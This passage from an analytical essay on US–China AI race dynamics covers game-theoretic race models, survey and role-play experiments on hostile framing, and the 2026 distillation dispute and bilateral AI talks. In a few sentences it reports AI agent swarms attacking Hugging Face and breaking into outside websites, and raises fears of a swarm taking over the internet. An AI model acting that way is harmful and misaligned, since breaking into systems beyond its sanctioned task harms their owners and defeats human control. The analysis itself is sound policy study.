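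So the forum argument still holds in a more careful model, where better security reduces safety. But this calculation counts only the disasters that the winner causes. The dangers of a careless or malicious actor using a stolen copy might easily outweigh the 25 points.

### What rivals know about each other

Laboratory security can also hide how capable a laboratory is. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Companies that test their own models can hardly avoid learning their own capability, so the practical comparison is between teams that know only their own capability and teams that know their rivals' capabilities too.

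When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the gap between it and its closest rival. If the gap is small, the leader cuts corners to stay in front. When capabilities are private, only a team that knows it is weak takes large risks, and such a team wins only if the others are weak too. Secrecy therefore helps when enmity is high and skill matters a lot, as in the third row of the table, but does harm in the second row. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which matters if the teams need an agreement.

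In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their model includes luck and a number, decisiveness, that measures how reliably a small advantage wins. They liken the case in which both sides' capabilities are public to a world where espionage makes secrets impossible, so strong laboratory security would move countries towards the case in which capabilities are private.

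They found that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. Countries that learn they are far apart compete less, while countries that learn they are close cut corners to win. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a large part in who wins, so cutting corners helps little and the second effect is weak. One example is the American missile build-up of the late 1950s. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. By 1961, when the United States discovered the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, revealed a close contest in space and set off a race.

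Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, and suggest looking at how confident developers are of rapid progress. By that measure, the AI race probably looks more decisive now than a few years ago, which is a point in favour of secrecy.

The case for secrecy is weaker if countries might slow down together. In both of these models, the teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and holding back can both be stable, and when the danger is high, racing is no longer stable.

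Firms can keep holding back because each can respond if it sees its rival speed up. Fudenberg and Koh found that this restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices. They model companies, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, but if the firms cannot observe each other well, each may carry on in the hope that the other gives up first.

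This matters for weight security only if protecting the weights also hides what the models can do, and a lab that protects its weights could still let outsiders test the models.

### When it pays to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when self-interest alone would lead a state to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. A state that pauses avoids that risk but gives up some speed.

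The results of this model depend mainly on two quantities. W is the advantage of winning, from 0 to 1, and it includes the hostility between the states. C is the harm from losing control of the AI, relative to the value of a safe win. C has no upper limit in this model, whereas in "Racing to the Precipice" a disaster is never worse than losing to a rival when hostility is at its maximum.

Take two equally capable states with W = 1 and fairly little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on the model's scale). The formulas give the following results:

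- **If C is below about 1.6**, both states race.
- **If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9**, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- **If C is above about 8.9**, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. At C = 1, reducing hostility would therefore turn a situation where a race is certain into one where trust could produce a pause. Weight security would have the opposite effect, because a prize that nobody can steal is worth more to the winner. But C has no upper limit, so persuading Beijing and Washington that they could lose control of their own AI might achieve more than any change in wording.

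The model also implies that a large lead can prevent a mutual pause, which complicates the case for seeking one. If W stays at 1 and one state has a lead large enough to win 88% of the time when both behave alike, that state pauses once C passes about 1.4, whatever the follower does. The follower will not pause until C reaches about 3.6, even if the leader has already paused. At C = 2, two equal states could both pause if they trusted each other, but with this lead, the leader pauses while the follower races and wins 38% of the time.

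These results come from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications. The states decide only once, the race ends when one succeeds, and both face the same known harm from losing control. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise this harm, citing open letters, American polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. Little of that evidence concerns Chinese leaders, who would have to share the belief for a pause to be stable.

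### Whether a secure lead buys time

The models so far mostly suggest that a valuable, well-protected prize makes a race worse. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic argue instead that a secure lead lets the leader slow down and be careful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an early version of this argument in a podcast interview reported in Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* in February 2025. He wanted to use export controls to maintain a two-year lead over China, and to use part of that time to work on safeguards.

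Amodei (2026) returned to the subject with more urgency in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democracies coordinate to limit the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states, including China. He did not want training to stop, and he accepted that China limits how much democracies can slow down. He warned that if they slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead", a passage Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

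For the argument to work, the lead has to be longer than the time that safety needs. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Current estimates of the lead are shorter:

| Source | Estimated American lead |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, from dozens of AI tests | About six and a half months |
| ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* | Six to seven months |
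| David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, quoted by 80,000 Hours | Six to nine months |
| Brookings | "Several months or more" |

On these figures, if American companies stopped for a year and China carried on at its present speed, China would be ahead after six or seven months.

China might not keep up its present pace, however. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They learn from American models through distillation, copy methods that have already worked, and read American research. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would go about six months without new American models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink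 the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

Suppose that Chinese companies progressed at half their present speed when they had no new American models to learn from. A lead of six and a half months would then last 13 months, just over the lower end of what Amodei wants. The figure of half is a guess, and even if China were completely cut off from new American models, it could still copy everything already released. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) was more optimistic, estimating that a tenfold advantage in computing power was worth one to two years and that safety measures would use up too little of that time to matter.

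Weight security is essential to this argument because a single theft could immediately erase the lead provided by the stolen model. But there is no public evidence that China has obtained the weights of a leading American model, so better security would mostly preserve the present lead rather than lengthen it. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei believes that security, together with chip controls and other measures, could widen the lead over the next three to five years. In the same essay, he worries that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. If he is right about both, most of the extra lead would come too late to help with that danger.

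A longer lead does not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the follower does not use a dangerous technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report, from the same line of work, that a larger gap reduces the risk when enmity is low and increases it when enmity is high. A follower that expects to suffer badly under the leader may gamble because it is far behind. If race framing raises enmity, it undermines the safety benefit of the lead that its users want to protect.

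The leader must also be willing to give up some of its lead for safety. Trump is not, at least for now. Kumari reports that he opposes slowing down and has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better, so the government could always find a reason to delay slowing down.

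A company that pauses alone risks losing its place to American competitors, even if America stays ahead of China. If Anthropic alone stopped for six months, it might still be ahead of the Chinese companies but would probably be behind OpenAI. Amodei calls for coordination to solve this, though he says some useful forms of it are legally difficult and would need the government's help. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

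He also says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is the company's own account, and none of these steps obliges a competitor to slow down. The evaluators could make restraint easier, but only if companies let their rivals know what the evaluators find, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back only while they can see each other's progress.

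## Experiments and role-play on hostile framing

The formal models take the hostility between rivals as given. Researchers can test whether talk of winning makes people more hostile by showing randomly chosen groups different texts and comparing their answers. Political scientists have run several such experiments in China, mostly about trade and territorial disputes, and one American survey tested messages about an AI arms race. Role-play exercises provide less rigorous evidence about what people do when AI models are stolen.

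### How the Chinese public reads American behaviour

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) used parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics to look for the misreading of motives behind the spiral model, and found it in both countries. Kertzer writes in his summary that it was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents, but Quek does not rank the two publics in the summary on his University of Hong Kong page, so it is safer not to rely on that comparison.

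They also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the dispute from the other side's position. This changed which policies respondents preferred, but often towards escalation. A Chinese reader who imagines herself as an American official determined to win may well conclude that China should hurry. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on American national security staff, likewise warns that taking the other side's perspective can amplify a conflict. However, *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reanalysed data from Chinese and American experiments and found that perspective-taking made people less inclined to escalate.

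*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) gives reason to doubt that a careful explanation of laboratory security would calm China. Bell and Quek surveyed the American and Chinese publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, and prompted respondents to think about four things that are supposed to ease the security dilemma: Jervis's point that outsiders can sometimes tell defensive measures from offensive ones, trade between the countries, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side frightens the other. None of the prompts readily reduced the sense of threat. But the first prompt was only a general reminder that some measures are defensive. The experiment did not test stronger evidence, such as an inspection showing that a particular measure is defensive.

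Of these studies, *Win-Win Deescalation* (Quek and Koo, 2024) comes closest to testing race framing. Its experiment, run during the US–China trade war, asked how the Chinese public would react if its government backed down but described the result as a win. Some of these descriptions reduced public disapproval of backing down. But America claiming victory in the same way could undo the benefit, even if America was the side backing down.

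This gives some support to the claim that race framing discourages cooperation, and suggests that it does so because an American boast makes a concession harder for Chinese leaders to defend at home. A company guarding its model weights requires no concession from Beijing, so the boast would probably do the most damage when the two governments were about to sign an agreement that each had to justify to its own public.

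An older experiment is relevant to the plan to build a lead first and bargain with China afterwards. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Quek and Johnston surveyed Chinese respondents in 2015 about a leader who makes concessions in a territorial dispute. Compared with a plain concession, approval was higher when the leader cited China's peaceful identity, harm to its development, mediation by the United Nations, or a switch from force to economic sanctions. Approval was lower when he backed down under American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks. If Washington describes a large American lead in AI as its means of making China accept terms, the Chinese public may see the lead as a military threat, even though it is not one.

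Public opinion does not tightly constrain Beijing, though. In a further set of national experiments, *Managing Nationalism* (2024), Chan and Quek found that the Chinese government's own persuasion made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, even when it did not change their feelings toward that rival. This persuasion worked less well on the most patriotic citizens.

### An American test of arms-race messages

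Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested messages about AI itself, on Americans. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people in 2018 and matched them down to a representative sample of 2,000 adults. All of them read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other groups read one short news article:

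- **Stay ahead:** the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- **Risk of war:** the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity:** the same warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One called for more investment in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other called for working hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

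The articles had little effect, except that the risk-of-war article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Zhang and Dafoe do not say in their text what this is a percentage of. The common-humanity article included the same warning but did not have this effect, so it is hard to tell whether the warning, its wording or Musk's name caused the drop. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error on a comparison between two groups is roughly an eighth of a standard deviation, so the survey could easily have missed smaller effects.

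The stay-ahead article gained nothing for people who favour race framing, which they might find awkward. But the control group had also been told about an arms race, so the experiment compares a little race framing with more of it, not with none. It also doesn't show how Congress would respond, and Congress is the audience most advocates of laboratory security want to reach. Respondents did not treat the two policies as alternatives, since the correlation between their answers to the two statements was only −0.05.

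Americans have become more convinced that their country is behind China in AI since the survey was conducted in 2018. At that time, 46% rated American AI research above average or the best in the world, and 52% said the same of China's. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that by July 2026, Americans were three times as likely to say China was more advanced as to say the United States was. Even so, only 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead.

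Telling policymakers that America is ahead might not make them feel safer. *The Damocles Delusion* reports an American experiment in which rising national power made people perceive more threat than declining power did. If policymakers react the same way, that may partly explain why nobody in Washington could tell Qian how large a lead would be enough.

A recent survey also covers China but does not vary the framing. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. They showed each person pairs of invented regulatory proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, put government or companies in charge, and set national or international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and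 respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are protecting a competitive position. If so, an AI agreement would start with lukewarm public support in the two countries that matter most to it. Years of hearing about a race could have produced this attitude, but so could being ahead of everyone else.

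### What players do when models are stolen

Role-play can show how one side's move changes the other side's next one, which a questionnaire cannot. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible technologies without seeing the others' choices, and it can keep its own choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice, and the game usually ends when someone builds AI powerful enough to transform society.

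Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, universities and training courses. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked, or were training to work, on AI development or governance. Twenty-one sessions took place in Britain, seven in America, seven elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore, and eight entirely online.

Theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. It went both ways, with American teams attacking secret Chinese projects as well as the reverse. Players who had neglected security were often taken by surprise near the end, when they learned that a rival had what they had spent the whole game building. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe three things that could follow a late theft:

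- the two sides escalated, with cyberattacks or military force;
- they hurried into negotiations;
- neither side reacted, so both deployed their AI and rolled dice to see whether it was safe.

From running these games, the facilitators think that a failure to secure AI systems is one of the likeliest triggers for a war late in a race, which supports the case for weight security. But keeping a lead did not ensure peace, because in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In line with Schelling's point about assurance, the facilitators came to believe that such attacks would remain likely unless the two governments had already agreed to leave each other's political systems alone. Without that agreement, the loser saw the winner's AI as a threat to its existence.

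Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and when they did, at least one of them usually cheated. No team that was ready to deploy the most powerful AI held back because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Some groups paused at an earlier stage, which often prevented a catastrophe.

The design of the game accounts for some of this. Each team has its own conditions for winning, so the players are in a race before anyone mentions one. After a treaty, the facilitator secretly asks every team whether it wants to cheat, which may suggest the idea to them. Teams use a single "cyber power" score both to steal and to defend themselves, so a team that improves its security also gets better at stealing. In Jervis's terms, the game makes defence indistinguishable from attack, so it cannot show how a rival would respond to a laboratory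 that improved only its defences.

The evidence also relies on the memory of the three facilitators, who helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They noticed that their mostly Western players were less comfortable playing China. Teams playing China tended to be careful about safety and steadier than teams playing the US, but this reflects how British and American players imagine Beijing. No one ran some games with hostile speeches and others without them. The facilitators want governments to give AI the priority of a national security issue, "though not necessarily framed as such", but their games did not test that advice.

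### From survey respondents to leaders

Members of the public do not set China's AI budget, but political elites generally respond to experiments more like the public than one might expect. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both groups and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between them. Chinese officials might still be an exception, since they have intelligence reports and careers to consider.

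Officials also decide in groups. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less in response to new information. A committee in Beijing that formed its view of American intentions when the chip controls began might therefore take little notice of another speech about winning the AI race, or of an end to such speeches.

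Experiments probably overstate the effect of any single text for two further reasons. Respondents usually answer minutes after reading, and the impression may fade within days. They also read the text in isolation, whereas an official sees it among hundreds of other reports. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) found in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* that adding context to a scenario weakened the effect of whatever the researchers were varying. But an official may hear about the race every week for years, and no survey of this kind can measure the effect of that repetition.

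### The missing experiment

Few researchers, if any, have varied the reason given for laboratory security while keeping the security the same. The experiment would not be complicated. Chinese policy experts would each read one news item about an American AI company, chosen at random from four:

| Group | What the news item reports |
|---|---|
| A | Routine company news, with no mention of security |
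| B | The company will isolate its model weights, vet everyone with access and limit outgoing data |
| C | The same measures, "so that America wins the AI race against China" |
| D | The same measures, "so that terrorists cannot obtain the model" |

The experts would then estimate how likely it is that Washington is seeking dominance, and say whether they would advise Beijing to spend more on AI, relax its safety rules or open talks. Comparing A with B would show the effect of the security measure, comparing B with C the effect of race framing, and comparing C with D what an American company would gain by changing its justification. C both names China and talks of winning, and either might cause offence. To separate the two, a fifth group could read that the measures were meant to stop Chinese spies.

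The researchers would need about 100 experts in each of the four groups, or 400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would require nearly 1,600 in all. They could roughly halve these numbers by asking the experts beforehand for their views of America, if those views predicted the later answers well (a correlation of about 0.7). A second questionnaire two weeks later would show whether the effect lasted.

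For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals about China, which shows that recruitment on this scale is possible in Washington. About a quarter of them reported professional pressure over their views, and many described a drift towards hawkishness that participants called "hawkflation". This gives Beijing one more reason to discount what American experts say in public. Pressure could also distort the same survey in China, where experts may have stronger reasons to give the approved answer. Asking them to predict what their colleagues would recommend might help a little.

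Chinese experts in group B, who read about new security measures with no reason given, will probably assume one based on years of American speeches, and that reason may well be the race. Groups B and C would then give similar results even if those speeches had done a great deal of harm. A null result would show only that rewording one announcement makes little difference, which is still useful to a company writing its next press release.

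## How Beijing answered American theft claims in 2026

Chinese officials responded to several American accusations of AI theft in 2026 by accusing Washington of seeking hegemony and threatening to retaliate if it punished Chinese companies, but they kept negotiating. About two weeks after the most detailed accusation, the two governments discussed AI at their trade talks, and their presidents then agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The accusations were about distillation rather than stolen weights, so the episode is limited as evidence about laboratory security.

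### From fraudulent accounts to six named companies

The 2026 dispute began in February, when Anthropic reported the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Toner later described to senators. In April the White House followed with a memo on distillation that accused China of "large-scale theft", according to a summary printed beside *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, senior American officials wanted Chinese companies investigated and threatened them with sanctions.

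The June suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models differed from the other steps, which were accusations or threats. It restricted what people could use, and it applied to foreigners in general.

The most detailed accusation came on 8 September from the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it had made their models much quicker and cheaper to develop.

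The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of all this. That is a much weaker charge than saying the government ordered it, and weaker than the April memo's charge against China itself, at least as Global Times summarised it.

The agencies described the stakes as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", and their executive summary does not argue that copied models could help terrorists or criminals. This was therefore race framing, though a mild form, because nobody promised to beat China. The agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious customers, give them subtly altered answers and share intelligence about them. These remedies did not depend on the race framing, since an advisory about keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading could have recommended them too.

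Some of the details are hard to reconcile. The models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. They also claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, while Toner doubted that it was the main reason Chinese companies were so close behind. The accusation could still be true, and Anthropic had made a similar one seven months earlier, though as a competitor of the companies it accused.

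### What the two ministries said

China's Commerce Ministry had already answered the July threats. A spokesperson said the claims had no basis in fact or law and called it typical "AI hegemony" to smear Chinese companies and threaten them with sanctions, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, which cited China's state news agency.

The ministry's answer to the advisory on 9 September was longer and angrier. Global Times printed it in English. The spokesperson made four main complaints:

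- **Double standards.** Developers everywhere use distillation, and American companies had themselves disclosed that they distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson did not name any of these companies.
- **Misuse of national security.** By having security agencies publish the accusation, Washington was tying the interests of particular companies to those of the state.
- **Unfair contracts.** The accusation seemed designed to justify American companies' broad geographic restrictions on who may use their models.
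- **Monopoly.** The sanctions threats followed a logic in which "the US alone wins and humanity cannot win together".

The spokesperson ended by saying that the two presidents had already agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, and that China was ready for "constructive and professional" discussions. The spokesperson also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted to suppress Chinese AI companies on the pretext of stopping distillation. A shorter report by the state news agency Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), also includes both the offer of talks and the threat.

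The Foreign Ministry's response the same day was much milder. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she had not read the specific reports. She credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, asked Washington to carry out what the presidents had agreed, and called for the two countries to work together more closely. In the remarks Global Times reported, she did not mention hegemony or countermeasures.

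The Commerce Ministry's complaints about security agencies and about America winning alone were objections to how Washington presented the problem. Critics of race framing can fairly cite these complaints as evidence that Beijing hears such language as hostile. They are weaker evidence that the language changed Beijing's response, because a neutral advisory naming the same six companies would surely have drawn a denial too, and probably a charge of suppression.

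The threat of countermeasures also depended on what Washington did next. It followed Schelling's advice to make clear how the other side can avoid the harm. The Chinese ministry was apparently prepared to answer accusations with statements and to retaliate only if Washington imposed sanctions.

The tone of an official reply can depend heavily on which ministry gives it. Both ministries answered the same advisory within a day of its publication, but their tones differed enough that someone who read only one reply could get the wrong idea of how offended Beijing was. The Commerce Ministry deals with sanctions and trade restrictions, so it had reason to warn Washington off, whereas the Foreign Ministry had a presidential visit coming up later in the month.

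Some of the Commerce Ministry's language was probably meant for other countries. The ministry said that distillation helps developing countries close the gap in AI, and accused Washington of keeping for a few companies what everyone should share. American talk of technological leadership makes that argument more persuasive. This possible downside of race framing has little to do with whether Chinese leaders feel threatened.

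### The September agreements

The next round of trade talks took place in the United States later that month. On 24 September, 15 days after the Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, a ministry spokesperson announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). He did not say what they had discussed.

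President Xi Jinping was in Washington that week. Before the summit, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and said China's position was the same. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* contrasts this with Xi's statement that AI should always remain under human control. A few weeks earlier, Trump had asked American companies not to slow down, so that the United States could stay ahead of China.

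On 25 September the White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its two commitments on AI. The countries had established a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the agreement on the channel to both governments, so the evidence for it does not rest on the American account alone.

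The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Trump prefers. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China attached importance to the American position and respected Washington's wording, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. The term itself hardly matters, but the difference between these accounts is a reason to be careful when only one side reports an agreement.

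Trump played down the subject afterwards. He told reporters that the two leaders had not spent much time on it, and that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue more fully on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which draws on the Treasury's text, presents the AI dialogue as one of several new channels between the countries, along with boards for trade and investment. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them.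 The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him warning that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the countries.

Bessent was speaking of cooperation, but earlier in the year he had described AI as a race with China. In June, Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that he considered falling behind China the greatest AI risk America faced. Boston 25 News' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same gala as Bessent and said both countries would gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation. Evidently the Chinese government was willing to work with an official who had publicly described AI as a race.

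Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, closing off a way for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the Commerce Ministry again threatened countermeasures. Xi still greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen on 18 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* calls the airport greeting a break with nearly five decades of precedent.

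On 19 November, before he met Xi, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then rejected "any form of globalist regulation" that might control or stifle it. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* notes that he has repeatedly opposed far-reaching international governance, arguing that it could hold America back in its race with China. The details of the incident channel were still on that afternoon's agenda.

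In the Chinese account of the meeting, both sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the overall relationship. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times reported that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

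Bessent described the most specific commitment a day later in a television interview. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) cites only Bessent for this. If his description is accurate, the agreement extends a November 2024 understanding in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

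| Subject | Status after Shenzhen | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| A first discussion of AI within the trade talks | Took place in September | China's Commerce Ministry |
| A continuing dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed | Both governments |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreed in September, with the details left for November | Both governments |
| Humans in major military decisions | Agreed, on one side's account | Bessent |
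| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Only an expectation | Bessent |
| An action plan and more cooperation on AI | A promise | The Chinese account of the meeting |
| International rules on AI | Rejected by Trump | Trump's APEC speech |

In the items that both governments confirm, they commit to talk to each other. None of these items requires a company in either country to develop AI more slowly, let inspectors in or give up a capability. The military commitment would be a real restraint, but neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping to it.

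### Why the talks survived

The events of 2026 show that race framing doesn't always prevent cooperation. American officials accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale copying and talked constantly about staying ahead, yet they still got a dialogue with Beijing. It is much harder to tell whether the dialogue would have been better without that language, because both governments had other reasons to keep talking.

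Trade was the most important of these. In the autumn of 2025, Trump and Xi made a one-year deal that partly rolled back their trade and technology controls. That November, Bessent expected the two to meet as many as four times in 2026 as both sides tried to preserve the truce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). So the meetings were planned before Anthropic published its report in February 2026. The first AI dialogue took place within the trade talks. In September, the leaders extended the truce until January 10, 2027, and they will have to decide by then what happens to it.

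Each side could also hurt the other badly. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and Beijing wanted to stop Washington from adding export controls. Governments with that much at stake will tolerate a good deal of harsh language. In late July, the month of the sanctions threats, Bessent and the American trade representative had a cordial call of more than an hour with China's vice premier. In Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026), a source familiar with the talks complained about Chinese measures that created new risks for American companies, but preparations for Xi's visit went ahead.

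The summer's incidents with AI agents are another possible explanation. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories reported similar events. Neither government wants to mistake a runaway agent from the other country for a deliberate attack, and a channel for reporting incidents is an obvious response. The incidents explain the channel better than the dialogue. enikos.gr's *Μπέσεντ* reported that Bessent was already saying in May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, that China wanted to discuss safety rules for AI. The attack on Hugging Face came two months later.

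In the same interview, Bessent said Beijing wanted to talk because America was ahead. Trump said much the same in September. This gives a little support to Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, who expect a lead to make China willing to negotiate. But the explanation comes from an interested party, and China had been asking for AI governance for some time. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reported that Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at the 2025 APEC summit.

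Washington's use of its lead fits the case for racing less well. In 2026, Trump treated the lead as a reason to refuse safety commitments, which he thought might endanger it, rather than as a way to obtain them from China.

The two governments had so many other reasons to meet that the meetings are weak evidence about the effect of race framing. Suppose, for illustration, that the talks had a 98% chance of going ahead if hostile language does no harm, and a 90% chance if it does serious harm, because the truce would have sustained them anyway. Someone who started out 50% confident that the language is harmless should end up only 52% confident. Washington also issued the November chip rule, which materially hurt Chinese companies, three days before a summit, and the summit went ahead. If a new restriction could not stop the two leaders from meeting, there is little reason to expect that an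 advisory would.

Beijing sometimes suspends talks in protest, as it did in July 2024, when it halted nuclear arms control discussions with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Its decision not to do so over distillation is therefore some evidence of how strongly it objected to the American claims. But the 2024 suspension was a response to arms sales, so Beijing may reserve such steps for actions rather than accusations.

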